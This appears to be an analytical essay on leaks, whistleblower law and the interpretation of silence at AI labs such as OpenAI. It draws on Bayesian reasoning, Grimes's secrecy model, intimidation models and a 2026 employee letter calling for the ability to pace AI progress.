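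These methods work as well against spies as against leakers, and the security team can't tell from a file log which of the two it has found. If leaking is rare, most of the people who look suspicious will be innocent. Suppose 5 of a lab's 5,000 employees leak, and the team's checks flag 90% of leakers and 1% of everyone else. The checks would flag four or five leakers and about 50 innocent employees, so only about 8% of those flagged would have leaked. If the team interviews everyone flagged, the innocent employees will probably tell their friends that they were questioned.

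### What happened in Washington

The US government has a longer record of cracking down on leakers than AI labs do. Prosecutions over leaks to the press rose under Barack Obama, and in 2011, after Chelsea Manning's disclosures, he ordered agencies that handle classified information to set up programmes to detect insider threats. In 2013 the Justice Department admitted that it had secretly obtained two months of the Associated Press's phone records.

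Reporters found officials more reluctant to talk. Gary Pruitt, who ran the AP, said a month after the agency learned of the seizure that some longstanding sources had become nervous about talking, even on subjects unrelated to national security. Some government employees his reporters used to check in with regularly would no longer speak by phone. Leonard Downie, a former editor of The Washington Post, heard about similar fears when he interviewed Washington journalists for the Committee to Protect Journalists in 2013. Scott Shane of The New York Times told him that most sources had worked in a grey zone between classified and unclassified information and were now afraid to enter it.

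Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union interviewed 46 journalists for a report the following year. Many said that officials had become less willing to discuss even unclassified matters, and that stories took longer because safe conversations were so much work to arrange. In March 2014 the Director of National Intelligence began requiring staff at intelligence agencies to get permission before talking to reporters about intelligence matters, whether or not the information was classified.

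All of this evidence comes from journalists or groups that defend them, both of which have reason to dislike leak investigations. Still, the interviews agree with one another, and the officials who stopped talking were unlikely to give interviews about it.

It is much less clear that leaking fell. Edward Snowden took his files while Manning was awaiting trial. Agencies' referrals of suspected leaks rose in some later years and fell in others, but they depend too heavily on what agencies choose to report to show whether leaking declined. The crackdown seems to have reduced routine conversations more reliably than it prevented large disclosures. Snowden expected to lose his career and perhaps his freedom, so a somewhat higher risk of prosecution was unlikely to stop him. An official who only wanted to correct a reporter's misunderstanding had far less reason to take a risk.

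A crackdown at a lab could deter employees with mild concerns more than those with grave ones. An engineer who believes a model will kill people may leak whatever the penalty, while a colleague with a modest worry about testing may stop mentioning it to anyone outside her team.

### What the law protects

American law protects some disclosures from AI labs, but mostly those made to officials or managers. The law most specific to AI is California's SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The table compares it with a general California law, federal labour law and a federal bill.

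| Law | Who has protection | What they may disclose | To whom | A reporter? | An outside safety group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or a covered colleague able to investigate or fix the problem | No | No |
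| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Suspected breaches of law | Government bodies, superiors, or colleagues able to investigate | No | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or managers | Pay and working conditions, when acting with or for colleagues | Colleagues, unions, officials, the public | Yes, within limits | Only on working conditions |
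| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Security weaknesses that foreigners could exploit, breaches of federal law, and serious dangers that a company fails to address | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors, or colleagues able to investigate | No | No |

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A salesperson who overhears something alarming is not a covered employee, and a researcher who thinks a chatbot gives bad medical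 advice probably has no catastrophic risk to report.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and tell their officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

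If SB 53 had been in force in 2024, it might have protected Aschenbrenner's memo to the board, since directors have authority over employees, but he would still have had to show that weak security posed a catastrophic risk. It would not have protected his document for outside researchers. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 worked on safety and were probably covered employees. SB 53 would protect their warnings to managers but not their conversations with METR or Greenblatt.

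Another California law bears on the phones. It generally bars employers from asking employees to show them personal accounts, including private messages, unless they reasonably believe the contents are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI could presumably rely on that exception, so the law would have done little to reassure the three.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is unusual because it can protect employees who talk to the press, even if they have no union. It could protect engineers who together tell a newspaper that their lab makes them work through the night to finish safety tests, because they are discussing working conditions. If they say only that the model is dangerous, they probably aren't discussing working conditions. The act generally doesn't protect attacks on a product that are unrelated to a labour dispute, or disclosures of trade secrets.

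Regulators can challenge a dismissal even when the employer says the worker broke its information rules. Google dismissed several employees in 2019 for what it called breaches of its data security policies. In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully monitoring staff who were organising protests and dismissing some of them. The dispute, much like the one at OpenAI, was over whether the company's stated reason was a pretext.

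Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would have fit Aschenbrenner's case better than SB 53 does, because it expressly covers security failures that could let foreigners steal AI technology. The bill went to committee and does not appear to have become law. If it had, Casar and his colleagues would have had less need to ask Altman for a promise. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

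Companies can promise more than the law requires, but outsiders can check a promise only if the company publishes it. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only one to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Others may have done so since. SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal reporting process and to tell covered staff about their rights, but not to publish their policies.

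OpenAI's record also shows that a published policy can leave employees uncertain about the rules. It had the most open policy of the seven labs, but a year later its safety staff were reportedly unsure whether they could talk to an auditor the company had hired.

### The case for enforcement

Labs nonetheless have good reasons to look for leakers. Some insiders are dangerous. Weeks before the October dismissals, authorities arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, Free Press Journal reports. A lab that ignored unexplained disclosures because the source might be a worried researcher would also miss thieves. Even a well-meant leak can help rivals and set back safety work, as the Astra leak apparently did.

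Enforcement can also help employees speak freely inside the lab. People argue more frankly in a meeting if they don't expect their words to be leaked. When Meta skipped questions that might look bad in public, its staff lost a chance to ask Zuckerberg about them. Dario Amodei's candour with Anthropic's employees also depends on thousands of people keeping his messages private. A leaker who wants a more open company may give its leaders a reason to share less with staff.

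This matters especially for safety staff, who need to see unreleased models and failed tests. According to Riley, OpenAI said after the October dismissals that its safety teams have access to internal insights that require deep trust. If executives come to see those teams as the most likely source of leaks, they can exclude them from decisions without dismissing anyone.

These arguments support punishing people who expose model weights, security weaknesses or colleagues' private remarks. They are much weaker when a disclosure embarrasses leaders but reveals nothing a rival or attacker could use, and they don't justify leaving staff to guess which rule a dismissed colleague broke. A lab worried about secrecy could describe the type of breach without revealing the information involved. It could also have a board committee, or someone else outside management, examine the evidence before dismissing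 a member of its safety staff. Managers would then find it harder to use a leak investigation against a critic, and staff would have more reason to believe a lab that denied doing so.

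## What can be concluded when nobody leaks?

Leaks continued at OpenAI and Meta after both companies dismissed people over leaks. But if a crackdown works, or a lab has always been discreet, a year might pass without a leak. The lab's leaders will probably say that their staff have nothing serious to complain about. Historians, who often have to decide whether something happened that no surviving document mentions, call this reasoning the argument from silence.

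### Four conditions

In 1966 the philosopher John Lange described when an argument from silence works for historical documents. A document's silence about an event is evidence against it only if the writer meant to list everything of that kind and would not have overlooked this event. Another philosopher, Timothy McGrew, later put the argument in terms of probability, so that silence is strong evidence against an event if the silence would have been much less likely had the event occurred.

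An absence of leaks suggests that an AI lab has no serious problem only if insiders would know about such a problem, at least one of them would want to tell an outsider and be able to, and the public would hear about it.

A problem at a lab can stay secret for several reasons. Most of Google's staff could not have leaked Dragonfly because they didn't know about it. An engineer who knows about a problem may expect the lab to fix it, or fear that publicity would help attackers. If she wants to talk, she may have no documents to convince a reporter, or work on a team so small that any story would identify her. Even if a reporter believes her, an editor may find the story too technical.

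Madsen and Yousefi model what people can infer when someone fails to deny a claim, and they suggest that silence often reflects a conflict between a source's motives. An engineer who is worried about a model but wants to keep her job has such a conflict. Outsiders can't tell her silence from that of a colleague who was never worried.

If each of the four conditions has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, a serious problem has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of becoming public. At 70% each, the chance is about 24%.

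### A silent year in numbers

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has a serious hidden problem. If it does, there is a 0.6 chance of an alarming leak within a year. If it doesn't, there is still a 0.2 chance of a false alarm, perhaps from an employee who misunderstood a test. The year passes without an alarming leak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance of a problem:

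(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 18%

Now suppose the lab had cracked down first, which cut the chance of a true alarm to 0.2 and of a false one to 0.1:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 28%

After the crackdown, a silent year tells the outsider almost nothing.

| What the outsider sees | Chance of a problem without a crackdown | Chance of a problem with a crackdown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 30% |
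| One silent year | 18% | 28% |
| Three silent years | 5% | 23% |
| A year with an alarming leak | 56% | 46% |

The row for three years is too optimistic, because its figures are calculated as if each year were an independent test. If a contract or a frightening manager kept everyone quiet in the first year, the same thing will probably keep them quiet in the third.

If a problem at a lab would have made a leak more likely, then silence lowers the chance that there is a problem, at least a little. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) examines the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is strictly wrong in such cases. But the drop may be too small to reassure anyone, such as from 30% to 28%.

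Silence can even be evidence of a problem. Suppose labs with something to hide watch their staff more closely, so that the chance of an alarming leak in a given year is 10% at a lab with a serious problem and 20% at one without. A year with no such leak would then raise the probability that a lab has a serious problem from 30% to about 33%.

A sudden halt in leaks is easier to interpret than a constant silence. If a lab averages ten independent leaks a year, six months with none would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so something has probably changed. The earlier leaks show that staff could reach reporters and that newspapers would print what they said. If the lab has not tightened access, changed its contracts or dismissed anyone, a halt is fairly good evidence that staff have less to complain about. If it did any of those things shortly before the halt, that is at least as likely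 an explanation.

### Secrets that many people kept

The probabilities above are invented. We can test how much a source's silence proves by checking it against facts known from elsewhere. Critics did this in a Victorian dispute that the philosopher Milstead uses as a test case for the Bayesian approach. Walter Richard Cassels had argued that early Christian writers did not know certain Gospels, partly because the church historian Eusebius, who had read those writers, mentioned no quotations from them. Bishop Joseph Lightfoot compared Eusebius with the surviving early works and found that Eusebius had passed over obvious quotations in them, so his silence about the lost works proved little.

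Some of OpenAI's old secrets allow a similar check. On 17 May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. In a passage that the programmer Willison reproduces, she wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who broke it or refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

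A few days later Vox published more, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases the departing employee had seven days to decide before the exit papers expired. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity, but according to Gizmodo, Vox found that he and other executives had signed documents containing it.

The equity provision dated from 2019, so it stayed out of the news for about five years. Nobody has published how many people knew. Staff generally saw the exit papers only when they left, so those who knew were mainly executives, lawyers, HR staff and former employees. Most of the former employees stood to lose a lot of money by talking. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the papers when he resigned in April 2024 and gave up equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

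In 2023, former OpenAI employees rarely criticised the company. OpenAI had threatened to take away their shares if they did, and the contract also stopped them from explaining why they were quiet. Some had surely left on good terms, but an outsider who didn't know about the contract could easily have concluded that they all had.

Far more people knew the second secret. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from staff discussions about the company's technology, but took nothing from the systems where the company built and stored its models. Executives told employees at a company-wide meeting that April, and also told the board. They didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, and they didn't tell the FBI because they thought the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the breach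 in July 2024, 15 months after the meeting. Leopold Aschenbrenner had mentioned a security incident on a podcast in June 2024.

OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023 and 770 that November, so perhaps 500 people learned of the break-in that April or soon after. They could have called a reporter, and newspapers would have printed the story. It most likely took so long to come out because few of them wanted to tell it. Many may have accepted the executives' reasons, and Aschenbrenner, who did object to the company's security, wrote to the board.

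Other internal news has travelled much faster.

| Information | Who knew | Time until the press had it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms | Executives, lawyers, HR and people who left | About five years | Few current staff knew, and former staff risked their equity |
| The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI | Perhaps 500 staff | 15 months after the staff meeting | Few wanted to tell |
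| Google's decision not to renew Maven | Staff at a meeting | Hours | None |
| Altman's "code red" memo | Most of OpenAI's staff | About a day | None |

Vox's second report quoted a message to OpenAI's staff that was only days old, alongside a provision that had stayed out of the press for five years. A lab can therefore leak constantly and still keep its most important secrets. If reporters obtain every memo about reorganisations, that is weak evidence that they would also hear about a dangerous flaw in a model.

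### How long a secret lasts

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose the secret. If N people know and each has a small chance p of exposing it in a year, the chance L that it is out after t years is:

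L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the N people gives the secret away in a given year. Grimes treats it as the average number of exposures per year, and the first formula converts it into the chance of exposure over the whole period.

He estimated p from three real scandals, by assuming that each had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People counted as knowing | Years until exposure | Exposures per million people per year |
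|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about four in a million, to be generous to conspirators. At that rate, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% chance of exposure.

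The figure is so low partly because Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, though he thought far fewer people knew. If only 1,000 did, the rate would be about 123 in a million. But Grimes acknowledges that p may also be too high, because all three secrets came out and the estimates leave out any that people have kept.

If 500 people knew about the 2023 intrusion for 15 months, Grimes's low rate gives about a 0.25% chance of exposure, and the FBI rate gives 13%. When the number of people who know a secret changes, the risk has to be added up over time, as Grimes (2016) explains in *Correction*. But even if that number had grown steadily from 500 to 1,000 as OpenAI hired, the chance at the low rate would still be under 0.4%.

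The intrusion came out anyway. One case can't refute a probability, but four in a million looks far too low for a lab. If that figure were right, silence would be almost no evidence, since fifteen months without a leak would lower a 30% chance of a hidden problem by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Memos don't fit the formula at all. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the model allows at most one expected exposure a year. Even if a million people knew a secret, the chance of its getting out within a day could not rise above 0.27%. A simpler version avoids this limit by letting expected leaks grow in proportion to the number of people who know:

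L = 1 − e^(−pNt)

If a memo to 4,500 employees has an even chance of reaching the press within a day, p is about 5.6% a year. If the intrusion had an even chance of coming out within 15 months, its p is about 0.11% a year, one-fiftieth of the memo's. Swapping the rates gives absurd results. The intrusion would probably have been in the newspapers within nine days of the staff meeting, and the memo would have had an even chance of staying secret for seven weeks.

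Leaking a memo is also a different choice from leaking news of the intrusion. Anyone who receives a memo can forward the text, and reporters want it that day. The intrusion came up at a meeting, and telling a reporter about it could have seemed disloyal, or likely to help other hackers.

The risk also changes over time, whereas Grimes's model treats it as constant. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls the process "memoryless", which means that a secret kept for four years is as likely to come out in its fifth year as it was in its first. Most internal news soon loses its interest, but a later event can revive it. In the spring of 2024 the dismissals and the exit agreements sent reporters looking for former OpenAI employees, and the story of the intrusion appeared within weeks. An outsider who wants to know how long a safety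 problem could stay hidden should therefore compare it with earlier safety problems rather than with memos.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Grimes's model leaves out what the people at the top do to keep a secret. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) focuses on this. Its model has a principal who can step in, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. In a lab, these could be the board, a manager and an engineer on his team. The board can't check whether the engineer's complaint is true, and the manager can threaten to punish her if the board steps in.

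Suppose the board investigates a manager whenever an employee complains about him, and never otherwise. If investigators arrive, the manager knows she complained, so he can threaten in advance to ruin her career if they ever come. If she believes him, she keeps quiet, nobody investigates, and he never has to carry out the threat. The board sees only a team without complaints. *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, a 2013 draft by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, calls this outcome "silent corruption".

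The proposed remedy is to make an investigation weaker evidence that someone complained. For example, the board could investigate 60% of the teams that complain and 30% of those that don't. The manager would then often face investigators even though the engineer had said nothing. To keep his threat credible, he would have to punish her anyway, and he could lose a good engineer and attract attention. The policy also has a drawback for the board, which would leave 40% of complaints uninvestigated.

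A further version, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), recommends getting people to complain first, then increasing enforcement without making each investigation more informative. Here the board could later raise its rates to 90% and 45%, because a complaint would still only double the chance of an investigation.

An anonymous reporting line may protect staff less than it seems to. If four people knew about a failed test and investigators arrive the next morning, the manager has four suspects, even if the report was unsigned. A newspaper story can narrow the suspects in the same way if it includes a detail that only a few people knew. Reporters can make a source harder to identify by waiting a week or combining several sources.

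The model also suggests a way to test whether silence reflects fear. If complaints rise after a lab begins routine inspections, although conduct has not worsened, fear was probably suppressing complaints before. But threats work less well on researchers whom a rival would quickly hire.

### Opinions that nobody voices

People may also hide their views when no one has threatened them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. Each person had kept quiet partly because everyone else was quiet.

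In one of Kuran's examples, slightly adapted, ten people all dislike a policy but differ in how many others must speak out before they will. One will speak alone, two will speak once two others have, and the rest need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. The first person speaks and nobody joins in. Now suppose one of the two who needed two others becomes a little braver and needs only one. She joins the first speaker, which is enough for the other person who needed two, then for the person who needed three, and so on until nine of the ten have spoken. Opinion has hardly changed, but an observer would see one critic in the first case and nine in the second.

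Twenty engineers at a lab might likewise each think a launch is premature but assume, because their colleagues seem calm, that the others disagree. The many documents about OpenAI's exit terms that leaked in the days after Piper's first report fit Kuran's account, although a single source could have supplied them all.

Public support can mislead for the same reason. In November 2023 about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. *Just to clarify*, an online discussion from the time, notes that only five of the nine people who wrote an interpretability paper and still worked there had signed. Nine people are too few to prove much, and somebody picked them out because the number was striking. But staff could see their colleagues signing, and the crisis had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt, so some probably signed without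 much enthusiasm.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies warned in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that automated AI research might make capabilities grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though some news reports said they demanded the slowdown itself. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

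Most of the people who signed had not been hiding a secret. Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, who both signed, had warned about AI risk for years, and in June Anthropic had published research that made much the same case. But outsiders and many employees could not see how many people at rival labs agreed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". Common knowledge, which Kuran's silent majority lacks, means that people know something and also know that others know it.

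Even people who follow the labs closely seem to have underestimated the support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi called the letter strong evidence of more support than he had expected. Kokotajlo became more optimistic about the future, largely because of it.

But some of that support was probably new. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only about a week earlier. Matthew Rahtz, who evaluates models at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years in the job. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. Both seem to have changed their minds, whereas Kuran's theory concerns people who reveal what they already thought. Without a confidential survey from before July, nobody can say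 how much of the support already existed.

Signing was also unusually safe, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed and both companies endorsed the letter. An open letter in June 2024 that criticised the labs' confidentiality agreements had only 13 signatures. The labs were smaller then, and that letter attacked their own conduct, so the growth from 13 to 1,134 doesn't measure how much dissent had been hidden.

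The anonymous signatures are more revealing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, counts 267 people who withheld their names, or 24% of the total. Some may have worried less about their employers than about online abuse or a government that dislikes talk of AI risk. Still, if nearly a quarter hid their names on a letter that their own leaders supported, presumably more would when they disagreed with those leaders.

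The letter's mild wording makes it a poor guide to how strongly people felt. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accused it of "softpedaling". thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and necessary to get so many signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in his own comment, writing that humanity must slow the race in order to survive. The number of signatures doesn't show how many others agreed with him.

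Most staff did not sign the letter. An estimate quoted by thezvi puts the share who signed at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. It relies on LinkedIn profiles, which probably overstate OpenAI's headcount, so the earlier estimate of 5% to 9% is more likely to be accurate for OpenAI. The rest may have disagreed with the letter, missed it, disliked petitions or feared the consequences. Organisers also seem to have focused on senior people. Not signing is therefore weak evidence that someone opposed the letter.

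Many people briefly kept the letter itself secret. Bloomberg was the first to report that it was circulating, on the day it was published, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). If more than a thousand people had known about it for a week and leaked at the memo's rate of 5.6% a year, the chance of an earlier leak would have been about 70%. How long it actually circulated isn't public. But the people who knew about it wanted it to succeed and had little reason to spoil the launch, so we can't tell from their silence whether they were content with their employers.

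Four months later, staff were saying harsher things in private. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees of both companies were clashing with executives over unreleased models that were hard to control in tests. Some staff wanted training to stop completely, and many of the anonymous critics called executives out of touch. The July letter contained no such criticism, and many executives could not have signed it if it had. Some of these disputes may have begun only after July, as the models improved. But anyone who took the letter's friendly tone as proof that staff and executives agreed would have been wrong by November, and possibly in July.
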